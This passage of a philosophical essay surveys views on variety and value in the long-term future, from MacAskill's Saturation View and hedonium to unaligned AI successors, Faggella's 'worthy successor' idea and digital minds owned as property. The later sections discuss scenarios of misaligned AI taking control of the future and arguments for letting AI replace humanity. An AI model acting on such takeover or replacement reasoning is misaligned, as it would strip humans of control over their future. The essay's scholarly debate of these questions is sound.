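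Bramble, a hedonist, thinks that purely repeated pleasures add nothing to a person's lifetime wellbeing. On this view, one mind reliving the same bliss for a billion years would gain nothing after the first time. Copying the mind avoids this problem because each copy feels the bliss for the first time.

The essay *Why I Hope (Certain) Hedonic Utilitarians Don't Control the Long-term Future* argues that anyone who wanted more pleasure has so far had to make people's lives happier, but that a civilisation with advanced technology could produce pleasure without creating anything like a happy life. People who became utilitarians because they wanted others to have happy lives might then find that they had been pursuing the wrong goal.

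### Other theories also favour copies

People who reject hedonism can still end up favoring a universe of copies. An objective-list theorist might work out which life best combines friendship, discovery and beauty, and then conclude that the best future is that life repeated trillions of times. In Forethought's draft on the Saturation View, MacAskill calls this the monoculture problem.

The draft compares two worlds of the same size. In Variety, everyone has an excellent life, no two people are much alike, and some are slightly better off than others. In Homogeneity, everyone is an exact copy of the best-off person in Variety. Most people would probably prefer Variety, but two widely accepted principles together imply that Variety is not better. Under Pareto, one world is better than another if both contain the same individuals and, in the first, some are better off and none is worse off.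 Under Anonymity, two worlds are equally good if they have the same number of individuals at each level of welfare.

Suppose Variety contains three people, with welfare 96, 98 and 100.

1. Raise the first two people to 100 and call the result Variety\*. By Pareto, Variety\* is better than Variety.
2. Homogeneity contains three copies at 100, so it has the same welfare levels as Variety\*. By Anonymity, the two are equally good.
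3. Homogeneity is therefore better than Variety.

The proof doesn't use totals, so it applies to many theories that reject the total view. According to Forethought's summary of the draft, these include average, critical-level and egalitarian views.

| What the view looks at | Variety | Homogeneity |
|---|---|---|
| Total welfare | 294 | 300 |
| Average welfare | 98 | 100 |
| Welfare above a critical level of 5 | 279 | 285 |
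| Gap between best and worst off | 4 | 0 |

One reader of Forethought's newsletter objected that the copies couldn't be so well off. If the best-off person in Variety has loving friends, each copy would believe in friends who don't exist, so Homogeneity would be a huge experience machine. On a preference or objective-list theory, the copies would have much worse lives than the original.

That is a good objection to copying individuals, but it doesn't rule out copying whole communities. Livermore (2024), in *Valuing Diversity*, imagines a civilisation sending out ships that will each become a permanent colony of about a million people. Robots will raise the first generation from frozen embryos. Using the same million embryos on every ship is cheaper, so it allows more colonies and more total wellbeing, but the colonies will all be very similar. The colonists have real friends and don't mind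 that near-copies of them live around other stars. Livermore thinks there is still a reason to prefer fewer colonies that differ from each other.

Lack of variety seems a weaker reason to object to many copies of an improved Earth than to hedonium. A commenter on MacAskill's replies to critics, published on his Substack, says that copying an improved Earth many times isn't obviously worse than a more varied future. People must be repelled by hedonium partly because each copy contains so little.

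### Whether variety is good in itself

Variety is useful because different people discover different things, and a varied civilisation is less likely to have staked everything on a mistake about what matters. MacAskill argues that it also has value beyond this usefulness. He asks us to imagine a moment of love or insight more wonderful than anything in history, which never happens because the universe is filled with copies of another moment that is very slightly better. He feels this as a tremendous loss. He also compares experiences with art, where the first *David* was worth more than any replica.

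His other main argument starts with a single life. If you could live for an extraordinarily long time, you probably wouldn't choose to repeat your best moment forever, even if you knew you would never get bored. Utilitarians often say that the boundaries between people don't matter in themselves, so MacAskill thinks they should want the same variety across lives as within one.

Critics reply that people can't really imagine never getting bored. Paolo Lammens, commenting on a forum version of Forethought's post, says that the welfare figures already include any harm that sameness does, so preferring Variety means counting that harm twice. Another commenter, JKM, replaces the wonderful moment with torture and argues that it would be strange to alternate the worst possible torture with a very slightly milder one, just for variety, when the milder one could be used every time. A reader of MacAskill's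 replies to critics on the forum LessWrong says they would choose the better of two experiences every time if they had no memory of having had either before.

The last case seems the fairest test, because copies in different galaxies don't remember each other's lives. Someone might still want a varied life, but they would have to want it without ever expecting to notice the difference. Some people do, and others find they no longer want it. MacAskill accepts that this gives people who don't share the intuition little reason to adopt his view.

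### How the Saturation View works

The view starts with a map of all possible kinds of experience. Experiences that are alike in mood, complexity, content and so on are close together on the map. How good an experience is doesn't affect its position. MacAskill compares a world to a set of lamps shining on a colour wheel. Each good experience lights up its own point and a small area around it, but as an area gets brighter, further light makes less and less difference.

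In the draft's formula, a good experience of type t with welfare u adds intensity at each point s on the map. The total at that point is

I⁺(s) = sum over all good experiences of u × κ(d(t, s) / R(u)).

Here d is the distance between two types, and R is how far the experience's light reaches. The function κ is 1 at zero distance and falls to 0 at the edge of that reach. I⁻(s) is the same sum for bad experiences, using the size of their negative welfare. The value of the world is then

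V = ∫ C(s) φ(I⁺(s)) dμ(s) − ∫ C(s) φ(I⁻(s)) dμ(s).

The function φ turns intensity into brightness, starting at 0 and rising ever more slowly towards 1. C(s) is the most value that point s can contribute, and μ measures the size of each part of the map. The total of C over the whole map is finite, so the value of a world has an upper and a lower limit.

In a small example, a map has four regions that can each contribute at most 1. Each experience lights all of its own region evenly and no other region, and φ(x) = x/(x + 1).

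| World | Welfare in each region | Total welfare | Value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copies of one type | 12, 0, 0, 0 | 12 | 0.92 |
| Four types | 2.75 in each | 11 | 2.93 |
| Far more copies of one type | 1,000,000, 0, 0, 0 | 1,000,000 | just under 1 |

The varied world has less total welfare than the first world but about three times the value, and no number of extra copies could make the first world as valuable. Another unit of the familiar bliss would add 1/182 to the first world's value, while a unit of a new kind of happiness would add 1/2, or 91 times as much.

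MacAskill wants the curve to bend much later than this. Under another function from the draft, φ(x) = x/(1 + x¹⁰)^(1/10), welfare in a region that is about half full still adds up almost exactly as it does on the total view. Two copies of a blissful mind are then almost twice as good as one, and further copies start to add less value only when there are astronomically many.

The Saturation View differs from an older idea, which Bostrom discussed and rejected in 2006, that two identical experiences are a single experience. On that idea, an exact copy adds nothing, but a copy in which one background object is a different shade counts in full. The best future could then be a vast number of almost identical lives. The Saturation View treats exact copies and near-copies practically the same way.

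### Barely good lives and repeated suffering

To avoid the Repugnant Conclusion, the view must also assume that barely good experiences can light only a limited part of the map. The draft illustrates this with a grid of nine cells. Eight stand for kinds of experience that matter a lot, which light neighbouring cells as well as their own. The ninth stands for barely good experiences, which light only their own cell. A world of barely good experiences is therefore worth less than 1, however many there are. Copies of a single excellent type can be worth up to 6, and a world with every type can approach 9. Adding barely good lives to a paradise still makes it better, but levelling everyone down to barely good lives, as the argument for the Repugnant Conclusion requires, would leave most of the map dark.

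MacAskill offers some support for this assumption. Creative insight and a sense of the sublime, for example, don't seem to come in barely good forms. But he also says that we may draw the map to fit our moral judgments, including the judgment that the Repugnant Conclusion is repugnant. Lammens calls the assumption an ad hoc patch, since barely good lives might turn out to be more varied than excellent ones.

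A life can also be barely good because its great joys only slightly outweigh its great agonies. Such lives could light up the whole map, and a commenter on Forethought's post argues that they bring back even the Very Repugnant Conclusion. MacAskill accepts that enough of these "rollercoaster" lives could be better than a paradise. He doesn't find this repugnant and is commissioning research on whether other people find it so.

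The rollercoaster case looks worse once we include suffering. If a world has 1,000 units of joy in each of the four regions and 3,999 units of a single kind of agony, the joys are worth 3.996. The agony falls in only one region, so it subtracts just under 1, leaving a value of about 3.0. That makes this world better than the one with 11 units of varied happiness and no suffering.

In his replies to critics, MacAskill mentions a version in which every kind of suffering darkens the whole map. This version would reduce this world's value to about zero, which seems much more reasonable. But doubling the agony would then lower the value by only another 0.0005. This is the problem with repeated suffering mentioned earlier, which the draft calls "cheap suffering".

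One alternative is to put no limit on how bad suffering can be. Then a guaranteed billion galaxies of suffering could be better than a billion billion galaxies of bliss that came with a minuscule chance of a large enough number of slightly bad lives. Another is to set the lower limit much further from zero than the upper one. No amount of happiness could then make up for a large and varied enough population of suffering lives. Someone with a suffering-focused view might welcome that result, but additional suffering would still count for very little once the total neared the lower limit.

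### Why there is a ceiling

Another newsletter reader asked why value should have a ceiling. A logarithm also gives each new copy less value than the last, but it has no upper limit. Suppose φ(x) = ln(1 + x), and a varied world has 3 units of welfare in each of the four regions. Its value is 4 ln 4 = ln 256. A world with 256 units of a single kind of bliss has a value of ln 257, which is slightly higher. Enough copies of one experience can therefore be worth more than any varied world, and because value is unlimited, the problem of fanaticism also comes back.

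MacAskill justifies the ceiling on value by saying that the range of possible experiences is limited. The ceiling gives people a reason to stop accepting gambles that together become a long shot. Suppose someone repeatedly trades a good future for a 99.9% chance of ten times as much welfare. Each trade looks sensible, but after 50,000 of them the chance of getting anything is about 2 in 10²². On the Saturation View, the trades stop being worthwhile once the extra welfare could only come from near-copies of what already exists in abundance.

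But a limit on the number of *kinds* of experience doesn't imply a limit on the value of each kind. The logarithm example has only four kinds, and the total value is still unlimited. A ceiling on the value of each kind is a further assumption, and the main reason to accept it is that it gives less fanatical results. The reader who suggested the logarithm thinks another happy person would be good news however many similar people there were.

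### What happens in distant galaxies

The Saturation View gives up separability, so beings we can never affect may change how good our actions are. Philosophers often object to giving up separability because whether it's good to have a child surely doesn't depend on how happy the ancient Egyptians were. *Egyptians, Aliens, and Okies* makes a version of this objection against a view based on averages.

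MacAskill replies that anyone who values variety has to give up separability, because whether something adds variety depends on what else exists. He also thinks this is a small problem. If two populations have different kinds of experiences, their values add up, and each experience covers only a tiny part of the range of possible experiences. The Egyptians would affect our choice only if we were thinking of creating near-copies of them. If trillions of replicas of Egypt already existed, he thinks it would be natural to prefer something new.

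Tobias Häberli, another commenter on the forum post, isn't persuaded. He argues that a view meant to deal with enormous populations should give good answers about them. Yet this one implies that torturing someone may hardly matter if enough similar torture has happened in places we'll never see, even though the other torture makes it no better for the victim.

An infinite universe makes the problem much worse. If it's varied enough, every kind of experience has already happened infinitely many times, so another happy life would add no value. MacAskill admits that we may well live in such a universe. He prefers to solve the problem by measuring intensity with hyperreal numbers, which include infinitely large and infinitely small quantities, so that another happy life still adds an infinitely small amount of value.

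That keeps our choices from being pointless, but it also undermines the case for variety. Like other views that limit the value of the whole universe, this one becomes linear in practice, so it would again be best to fill our galaxies with copies of whichever experience added most value per unit of resources. Limiting only the value of the difference humanity makes would prevent this, but can favour a plan that is worse for the universe.

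### Better for nobody

The philosopher Elliott Thornley thinks it's obvious that Homogeneity is better. In a comment on the newsletter, he points out that moving from Homogeneity to Variety makes somebody's life worse and nobody's better, since the people who live there don't care about the extra variety. He cites a remark in Bostrom's *Deep Utopia* that what matters about a utopia is how good it is to live in, not how interesting it is to look at.

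On the Saturation View, it is always an improvement if people become happier without becoming more alike, so the first step of the earlier proof holds and only the second fails. But the view can imply that the world would be worse if a hundred people who live in very different ways all took up the same life, even if each of them would be slightly happier.

MacAskill answers that the claim that variety has value is about the pattern of value in the world, and that nobody who values art or nature for its own sake can accept an unrestricted Pareto principle either. The blog post *The Reified Referent* replies with an example of two people in sealed rooms who will never learn of each other. In one world, both eat a wonderful meal. In the other, one of them gets an equally enjoyable foot massage instead. On the Saturation View, the second world is better, though neither person could care which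 world they were in. According to the post, this makes sense only if we imagine an observer who gets bored watching two identical meals.

The post admits that nobody in the two rooms experiences the *sum* of their welfare either, so the total view also seems to need an outside observer. It answers that adding counts only what individuals feel, but commenters objected that adding is itself a choice among ways of combining welfare. *Value Holism* (Chappell 2011) had already offered a different reply to defenders of the total view. These defenders think that failing to create a vast happy population is a loss, though it is a loss for nobody, because those people never exist. So they can't insist that whatever is worse must be worse for someone.

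Chappell's reply works well for choices about which minds to create, including the choice between hedonium and something more varied. It works less well for the hundred people, because they exist either way and would all gain from becoming alike.

### Earlier proposals and the problem of the map

Chappell himself proposes that things count for less the less distinct they are. He tests this on a digital person who is about to split into a hundred. Ninety-five of the successors will have exactly the same future, and the other five will each have a different one. Someone who would rather improve the five unusual futures than the one shared by the other ninety-five is strongly committed to the principle. Chappell leaves open whether extra copies count at all. He also notes the disconcerting implication that if most hens on factory farms have nearly identical experiences, their suffering matters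 less in total than we would expect.

Livermore avoids that consequence. His "heteric welfarism" values the diversity of good experiences alongside the amount of wellbeing and how equally people share it, while suffering counts the same whether it's common or rare. To measure diversity, he suggests the economist Martin Weitzman's method, which starts with one experience, repeatedly adds whichever remaining one is closest to those already chosen, and sums the distances. If two experiences are 1 apart and a third is 10 from both, their diversity is 1 + 10 = 11. An exact copy would add nothing to that figure, but on Livermore's view it would still add its full welfare. Enough hedonium would still outweigh a varied world, unless there is some minimum of diversity that no amount of welfare can replace, which Livermore suggests as a possibility.

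These views also differ over what has to be varied. Livermore prefers to compare whole lives. This gives a reason to save members of a rare culture before the same number of people from a common one, although he thinks equal respect may matter more. MacAskill leans towards comparing single experiences, partly to avoid favouring people with unusual lives. On that view, it makes no difference how the experiences are divided among people. A galaxy of copies of one person, whose long life included every kind of joy, would be as good as one in which everyone specialised in something different.

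All of them need some way to say how different two experiences are, and every way proposed so far is partly a matter of taste. MacAskill says that for now the map is a mathematical structure chosen to give the results he wants. Cosmos Institute's *Optimization and its Discontents* objects that a theorist who draws the map to fit his own intuitions will get those intuitions back as conclusions. The essay follows John Stuart Mill in valuing variety because people find out which lives are good by trying them. That is an excellent reason not to build hedonium now, but it would no longer apply in a civilisation that already knew which lives are good.

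Drawing a map to fit our judgments is a normal way to build a moral theory, and Chappell defends it on those grounds. It causes more trouble when someone uses the map to reach conclusions we don't yet have judgments about. MacAskill suggests that a future full of joyful and very diverse human-like lives might achieve only a small fraction of the possible value, because alien and artificial kinds of experience could cover most of the map. If human-like experiences covered half of it instead, the same future could achieve about half the possible value. Until someone can justify the distances on the map, the Saturation View gives us a reason to want many kinds of minds, but we can't use it to work out how much value we would lose by having only our own kind.

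## Successors that do not share human values

A future full of varied minds might contain no humans. If most possible experiences are artificial or alien, a civilisation that replaced humanity could still have much of the range of experiences MacAskill describes. Whether that replacement would be a triumph or a catastrophe depends on the successors. They might be highly capable but feel nothing, in which case none of those experiences would occur. Or they might be conscious, with pleasures and aims that would make little sense to us.

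### A society with nobody in it

Unconscious successors could take over without a war or an accident. In *The Future of Human Evolution*, Bostrom (2004) describes a scenario that begins with emulations. Engineers learn to separate a mind into modules, such as one for arithmetic and one for language, and to connect modules from different people. Modules that follow a common standard earn more because they work with more of the other modules. An emulation then has little reason to do its own accounts when it can rent a better arithmetic module. Later it rents a module to put its thoughts into words, and another to manage its life according to its goals. Emulations that still do these things for themselves are less efficient, and the others outcompete them.

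Only single modules and vast colonies of modules might remain, with nothing in between that resembles a person. Bostrom compares them with companies and countries, which are very complex but, most people assume, feel nothing beyond what their members feel. When a company no longer benefits anyone, we close it without thinking we have wronged it. A civilisation made up of such modules and colonies could be richer and cleverer than any in history and still be "an uninhabited society", which Bostrom compared to a Disneyland without children in *Superintelligence* (2014).

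The problem with this future is that nobody in it is conscious, so nobody benefits from it. On Bostrom's view, the lack of biology is not a problem, because it makes no fundamental moral difference whether a mind runs on neurons or silicon. A hedonist would give this future the same value as extinction. It could be worse than extinction if it spread to places where other conscious life would have flourished. But someone who thinks preferences matter even without experience might rate it higher, because the colonies might still have preferences and satisfy them.

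In Bostrom's second scenario the workers stay conscious but do nothing except work. People enjoy jokes, games, art and friendship for their own sake, and they have these tastes because they once helped their ancestors to reproduce. In future, selection might instead favour ceaseless drudgery, aimed at "improving the eighth decimal of some economic output measure". Hanson expects his ems to rest and fall in love because this makes them better workers, and Bostrom asks what happens if it no longer does.

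### What the selection argument needs

Bostrom uses the term "Panglossian view" for the optimistic argument that evolution has a good record, having turned microbes into beings who write music. But our own history tells us little about how likely that progress was. Even if life died out early on 99.9% of the planets where it arose, anyone who wondered about it would live on one of the remaining planets and look back on a long history of progress. Even a reliable trend can also end when conditions change. Human desires are already poorly suited to maximizing reproduction in modern conditions. A man who wanted as many offspring as possible would donate to every sperm bank he could find, and hardly anyone does.

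This makes Bostrom's scenarios possible, but they are likely only if several other things are true. First, minds assembled from rented modules have to outperform integrated ones. Bostrom acknowledges that they may not, because a mathematics module might work well only with a language module built to fit it. The best bundle of abilities could then be about as large as a human mind's. *Technology will destroy human nature* (Sotala, 2012) lists an inability to become mindless outsourcers among the technical limits that might protect us.

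It also has to be possible for a productive mind to lack experience. Nate Soares, Yudkowsky's colleague at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, suggests imagining a time machine that takes random actions and then resets the universe, repeating this until the universe ends up full of paperclips. In the history that survives, the machine would look like a brilliant planner that built and defended factories, though it never had a thought. The example shows that steering the world doesn't logically require consciousness. But nobody can build such a machine, and the methods available to real minds might require consciousness.

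Play and art might survive as signals. A peacock's tail shows that its owner is healthy enough to grow one, and a poem may show something similar about a poet. But a mind that can let others inspect its code has less need to demonstrate its abilities by writing poetry. Somebody must also be willing to give up play and art for competition to eliminate them, and Bostrom points out that some people alive today would happily copy themselves and do without leisure to get ahead.

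Finally, a group that grows more slowly than others can lose much of its share of the economy without becoming poorer. Suppose people who make time for play start with 99.9% of all wealth and pure workers start with the rest. If the first group's wealth grows by 2% a year and the second's by 3%, the two draw level after about 700 years. By then the playful group holds only half of all wealth, but it is more than a million times richer than when it started.

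Bostrom gives several reasons why property might not protect the playful group for ever. The workers could rob them, or get governments to pass laws in the workers' favour. Nobody yet owns the distant galaxies, which may go to whoever expands fastest. The playful group's descendants might lose their taste for play. Even if everyone wants a playful way of life to survive, each person may leave others to pay for it. The point about galaxies seems the most serious, because the playful group could lose them without anyone breaking a law or changing their mind.

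### How coordination could stop it

A society could try to prevent ruthless workers from ever arising. Error-correcting codes could keep copies exact, but new combinations of modules might still behave in unexpected ways, and some of the people available for copying already have the wrong preferences. Preventing every such change might require a society that never changed.

Bostrom prefers to change the incentives by taxing outsourcing and subsidizing minds that enjoy their lives, which would limit outsourcing to the tasks where it saves the most. But a country that did this alone would fall behind its rivals. He concludes that only a singleton, a world order with a single decision-making power at the top, could control evolution for long. It could be a democratic world government, a dictatorship, a superintelligent machine or even a shared moral code that included its own enforcement.

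The argument for a singleton is good if competition favours minds without experience or play, but Bostrom says we have no strong reason to believe or deny that it does. A singleton also has dangers, since a power strong enough to stop evolution permanently could also keep a tyrant in office indefinitely.

### Whether losing one value loses them all

A single powerful AI with the wrong goals could produce a valueless future even without competition, according to Yudkowsky's *Value is Fragile* (2009). Yudkowsky says a full defence would draw on three-quarters of his posts on Overcoming Bias, but the main argument has roughly four steps.

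1. Human values have many parts, which we have because of the particular way humans evolved.
2. Some of these parts are essential. A future with all the others but without one of these would be worth almost nothing.
3. Intelligence can't supply a missing part, because a mind that doesn't care about something has no reason to start caring.
4. A powerful enough mind will shape the whole future around what it does care about.

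So unless someone passes human values on in detail, the future "will contain almost nothing of worth".

Yudkowsky supports the second step with three examples. A mind that had every human value except a dislike of repetition might replay one excellent experience until the end of time. If it valued the feeling of discovery but not discovery itself, it would give itself the feeling without discovering anything. If it valued everything except experience, it would make real discoveries that nobody enjoyed, although he isn't certain such a mind is possible.

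These examples are convincing only if values combine more like a product than a sum. Suppose there are ten goods, and spending r units of resources on one of them produces √r of it. The best way to spend one unit is to divide it equally among the ten. An AI that cares about only nine of the goods will divide it equally among those nine. The AI still achieves 95% of the best possible result if the value of the future is the sum of the ten amounts, but it achieves zero if the value is their product. Consciousness probably works like a factor in a product, because the other goods may be worthless with nobody to enjoy them. Humour seems more like one item in a sum. Anyone who would welcome hedonium will reject the example of repetition, and one reader rejected it in the comments on LessWrong.

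Other readers there attacked the third step. They argued that a creature that never gets bored will get stuck in a rut, so boredom should appear in any mind that has to compete. Yudkowsky answers that most minds would explore only while it was useful, then repeat the best thing they had found. That is convincing for an AI without rivals. With rivals, exploring might stay useful for a very long time, so the critics may be right that competition would preserve curiosity. But competition might preserve only the useful part of curiosity, and Bostrom's argument suggests that nobody would need to enjoy it.

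Hanson said he had read all the posts and still disagreed, and asked whether Yudkowsky thought the universe had been terribly lucky to produce human-like values rather than others. Yudkowsky replied that evolution's path looks fortunate to us because we judge it by the values it gave us. This suggests that other minds would feel equally lucky to have their own values. Yudkowsky accepts this, but thinks people should still judge the future by human values because they have no others to use.

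Another reader worried that people differ so much that a future built on someone else's human values could still be horrifying. Joe Carlsmith has since generalised this point. If slightly different values always lead to very different futures when a powerful mind pursues them to the limit, each of us should dread a future that other people have optimised. Carlsmith doesn't dread such a future. He suspects that many people would reach similar values if they reflected for long enough, and that he would quite like their ideal futures.

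Carlsmith also thinks the usual example, an AI that wants only paperclips, makes fragility look more certain than it is. An AI that is trying to be helpful and honest, but has a slightly wrong idea of what that means, might have to go to extremes before the error became disastrous. An AI that wants at least one paperclip, rather than as many as possible, would leave almost everything for others. Even a little concern for what other beings want could make an enormous difference if the AI's own wants were easy to satisfy. And people with suffering-focused views needn't object much to a future full of paperclips, because paperclips don't suffer.

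The argument is therefore strongest for an AI that lacks consciousness or any concern for it, has unlimited wants and faces no opposition, and much weaker for one that is nearly right about what matters. Yudkowsky's own list of essentials is also short: sympathy, boredom and consciousness. He says we might want to be friends with aliens who had evolved just these (*In Praise of Boredom*). That standard is much easier to meet than inheriting human values in detail.

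### Strange successors that humans might welcome

Yudkowsky wants the future to look different from the present. If things go well, he expects a galaxy of beings whose pleasures he couldn't share and whose lives he couldn't understand. Soares says he wants a strange future too. He hopes for friendships with digital minds, meetings with aliens who strain our idea of what is good, and children whose goals would amaze him. He also thinks humanity never building superintelligence would be a catastrophe. But he expects a misaligned AI, one whose aims aren't what people would ideally want, to leave a wasteland by default, because nothing in the process of building it would aim at a wonderful kind of strangeness.

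Soares is more hopeful about aliens, since evolution shaped them as it shaped us. He would much prefer a universe run by a randomly chosen alien species to an empty one, but he puts the chance that many advanced alien species are conscious at only about a quarter to a third. Yudkowsky similarly guessed in the comments on his essay that evolved aliens were very likely to have something like pleasure and pain and moderately likely to get bored as we do. He thought an accidental AI was less likely to have either trait. The two share a theory of mind design, so their agreement is only weak further evidence.

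Matthew Barnett, in *Analyzing the moral value of unaligned AIs*, thinks many people undervalue such AIs because they picture the paperclip maximiser. He bases this partly on his own Twitter poll, which can't tell us much about general opinion. But he is right that this picture needs justification. Barnett argues that AIs might turn out to be more conscious than humans, or more eager to create happiness, since few humans organise their lives around that aim. Current AI systems also learn largely from human writing, so we shouldn't assume that their values will be a random draw from all possible values. But they may not keep anything they learned from us once they become far more powerful.

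### When an unaligned AI would be a good successor

In 2018, AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano proposed that an AI is a good successor if handing it the universe would be better than a gamble with a 90% chance of an aligned AI and a 10% chance of extinction. He calls an AI aligned if it tries to do what its operators want. On the scale used here, if an aligned AI would lead to a future worth 0.8, a good successor would have to lead to one worth at least 0.72.

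Christiano argues that if an AI can suffer, we shouldn't mistreat it, but it doesn't follow that it would be good for the AI to get what it wants. Sympathy tends to blur this distinction. He thinks it's just as realistic to imagine an automated PepsiCo spreading through space and pursuing its own strange version of profit as it is to imagine AI successors as humanity's children, making their own strange art. He also warns that companies will be able to design AIs that seem lovable, so people who question such an AI's goals could look like monsters.

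He still thinks some unaligned AIs would be good successors, and his main example is deliberately odd. Suppose we simulated an Earth-like world until it evolved a civilisation, then gave that civilisation control of our world. If every civilisation in the universe did the same, they would in effect be swapping worlds, which seems better than each taking a 10% risk of extinction. Selfish civilisations could cheat by accepting a new world and keeping their old one, so we would first have to test whether the simulated civilisation would hand over its own world, and we may be in such a test ourselves.

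Christiano calls this idea insane and thinks it's a hideously impractical way to build an AI. It's still useful as an argument, because it's hard to say why a civilisation much like ours would deserve the universe less than we do. But one reader replied that such a civilisation seems a good successor only because we expect it to share our deepest values, so it's aligned in every way that matters. That seems right, and it means Christiano's view is closer to Yudkowsky's than the word "unaligned" suggests. We can't learn much from the example about AIs that come from a process nothing like evolution.

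Christiano guessed that the expected loss from building an unaligned AI is about a quarter smaller because the AI might be a good successor, though he said more thought could change this reduction to zero or to above 90%. He would still build an aligned AI if possible, even if a good successor were available, because this would leave people time to think before they do anything irreversible.

### Worthy successors and the "humanity forever" view

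The entrepreneur Daniel Faggella thinks humanity should aim to build a "worthy successor", an AI so advanced that people would willingly cede control to it. Samuel reports on a meeting about the idea in *Inside the symposium where AI researchers debate creating humanity's 'worthy successor'*. Faggella mocks the hope that humans will stay in charge as an "Eternal Hominid Kingdom". He wants to see the growth of something he calls "potentia", which he thinks could far surpass human happiness and love.

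*Alignment and succession*, an essay from the blog No Set Gauge, criticises this outlook. It distinguishes giving AIs control from letting them become the only beings with experiences. The essay accepts that AIs might reasonably change how societies govern themselves, but finds it troubling to suggest that humans should stop making choices about the world or even their own lives. People who look for one ultimate value tend to pick something like complexity, but on one standard mathematical definition, random noise is maximally complex. Entropy is no better, because a thin cloud of gas would maximise it. The essay argues that inventing a new word only hides the problem. It compares Faggella's position to offering a forest lover plastic plants and drones that are greener and livelier than the real thing.

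Readers answered that a plastic forest would obviously be worse, and that real forests could be much better than they are. Loggers have cut down most of America's ancient redwoods, and few people would object to getting them back. The parable is a good argument against a crude description of what makes forests good, but it doesn't show that nothing could improve on a forest, or on us. One defender of Faggella takes "potentia" to mean life growing more complex in ways that respect individual people. That is more attractive, but still too vague to use for choosing a successor.

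The essay's solution is that people don't have to prove humanity is best. They may defend themselves and their descendants simply because they are protecting their own. One reader pointed out that an AI could use the same principle to justify taking over the universe. The principle gives humans a reason to resist replacement, but it gives an impartial judge no reason to think the future would be worse without them.

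Moorhouse contrasted two attitudes in the online discussion where he described the "missing mood". People with a "humanity forever" view think great futures carry on our values in many particular ways, and that a future run by AI successors could be empty of what we care about, even if it contained a lot of moral reflection. Others think any great future must have values radically unlike ours, and perhaps inhabitants radically unlike us. He placed Faggella in the second group. Both groups want to avoid an AI catastrophe, but they could disagree profoundly about what should come afterwards, unless they can strike a bargain.

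Yudkowsky and Soares don't fit neatly into either group. They would be happy for the inhabitants of the future to be unrecognisable, provided that human values had guided the changes. They care most about how the successors came to be so different, which can't be determined from a description of the finished society.

### Whether better beings should replace us

Suppose we were sure that our successors would be better off and morally better than humans. In *Earth-Cosmos Binary*, Baum and Owe (2022) pose what they call the Difficult Question: should humans accept being replaced by something superior in every morally relevant respect, if it meant that all humans would die? One reason to say yes is that evolution shaped humans to reproduce, so it would be a remarkable coincidence if we were also the best possible way to arrange matter. Yet it seems unfair and far too demanding to ask people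 to bring about the deaths of everyone they love.

This needn't be prejudice in favour of our own species. Baum and Owe find the arguments against such prejudice completely convincing, and they point out that the question is just as troubling when asked about all life on Earth.

Part of the trouble is that so many people would die. We can set those deaths aside by supposing that everyone alive lives out a long and happy life, nobody chooses to have children, and the successors inherit the world. On the total view, this is clearly an improvement if the successors' lives are better and at least as numerous. On a standard person-affecting view, it may be neither better nor worse. Many people would still feel that something terrible had happened, and they would need a reason other than anyone's welfare to explain why.

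The philosopher G. A. Cohen thought that if something is valuable, we have reason to keep it even when we could replace it with something more valuable. For example, we have reason not to burn a good painting to make room for a finer one. Mogensen explains how Johann Frick applies this idea to humanity, which Frick thinks is valuable in itself because of its unique intellectual, emotional and ethical capacities. This would explain why most people want humanity to continue but don't want to make the population as large as possible. It also counts against replacing humanity, even with better beings.

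In *Death and the Afterlife* (2013), Samuel Scheffler imagines learning that you will live a full life but that Earth will be destroyed thirty days after your death. He thinks many people would lose interest in much of what they do, and not only in long projects such as cancer research, because they rely on others to carry on what they value. This gives us a reason to want successors, but not necessarily human ones. Digital minds who loved our music and continued our science might be enough. Scheffler's later work also appeals to our love of humanity itself, which digital minds might not satisfy.

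A perfectionist values excellence, such as great art or discoveries, apart from any happiness it brings. Mogensen thinks it's more plausible to average excellence than to add it up, just as a director's career might have been better without the weaker late films. A perfectionist might then prefer a short, brilliant human history to a long and comfortable one, so perfectionism isn't a dependable reason for humanity to continue. It's also unclear how to apply the theory to successors. On one version, excellence means fully developing the capacities essential to your kind. If our descendants evolved into contented simpletons, like the Eloi in H. G. Wells's *The Time Machine*, they wouldn't fall short by this standard, because they would be judged by the capacities of their own kind rather than ours.

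Mogensen has doubts about Frick's argument too. Anyone who combines it with neutrality about creating happy people faces the problem described earlier, that adding neutral lives can cancel out other gains, perhaps including the gain from humanity's survival. Cohen also meant his principle for things that are good on the whole, and humans are capable of enormous evil. Robert Nozick wrote that after the Holocaust it would no longer be "a special tragedy" if humankind ended. Humans are also destroying many species, which matters to anyone who wants to conserve valuable things. For several groups of animals, extinction rates over the past 500 years are at least as high as those that produced the great mass extinctions.

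These doubts weaken Frick's reason but don't remove it, because people can value a family or a country while knowing the worst about it. Neither Cohen nor Frick provides a way to compare this reason with the happiness of a galaxy of better-off successors, and someone who holds the total view will say that the reason is tiny by comparison.

We may not have to compare them. Frick's reason requires humanity to continue, which it can do without owning everything. Baum and Owe propose keeping Earth and its surroundings for the life already here, and using the rest of the reachable universe to create as much value as possible. Even if humans and other Earth life kept the whole Milky Way, the successors would give up only about one galaxy in 20 billion. Baum and Owe admit that they can't refute someone who would optimise Earth as well, but that person would end humanity to improve the future by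 less than one part in ten billion.

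## Digital workers owned as property

Sharing the universe with our successors makes sense only if they can own their share, but people might own them instead. In one possible future, there are ten billion humans and a trillion digital minds, a hundred for each person. The digital minds run the factories, write the software and teach the children. Companies own most of them and rent out copies. An owner who needs more workers makes more copies, and deletes the old ones when a better version comes out. Humans work only if they want to. The digital minds seem cheerful, and if anyone asks, they say they like their jobs.

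Such a society could arise without anyone planning it. People already own software and may copy, alter or delete it as they please, so the law would only have to stay the same while the software became conscious. MacAskill expects companies to train AIs not to ask for rights, so that the companies can go on owning them and keep most of the profit from their work. By the time anyone seriously considered whether AIs should have rights, people would be used to an arrangement that benefits them, and laws enforced by AI could make it permanent. He also expects almost all future beings to be digital, in which case a mistake about how to treat them would affect nearly everyone who ever lives.

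A hedonist who holds the total view might have no complaint. If the workers really are happy, there are a hundred happy minds for every human, and on this view it doesn't matter who owns them. But the society could be much worse than it looks.

### Misery, mediocrity and deletion

An owner judges a digital worker by its work, and a mind in pain might work just as well as one that isn't. Training it not to complain could remove the complaints but leave the pain. *Propositions Concerning Digital Minds and Society* (Bostrom and Shulman, 2023) describes an AI that learns by reward and penalty and controls a virtual animal with damage sensors. It would learn to cradle an injured limb and search for virtual painkillers, the sort of behaviour scientists treat as evidence of pain in animals. If the virtual animal gives us reason to worry, so does the same learning algorithm working on a spreadsheet,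 but hardly anyone would worry about the spreadsheet worker because it has no body with which to show these signs.

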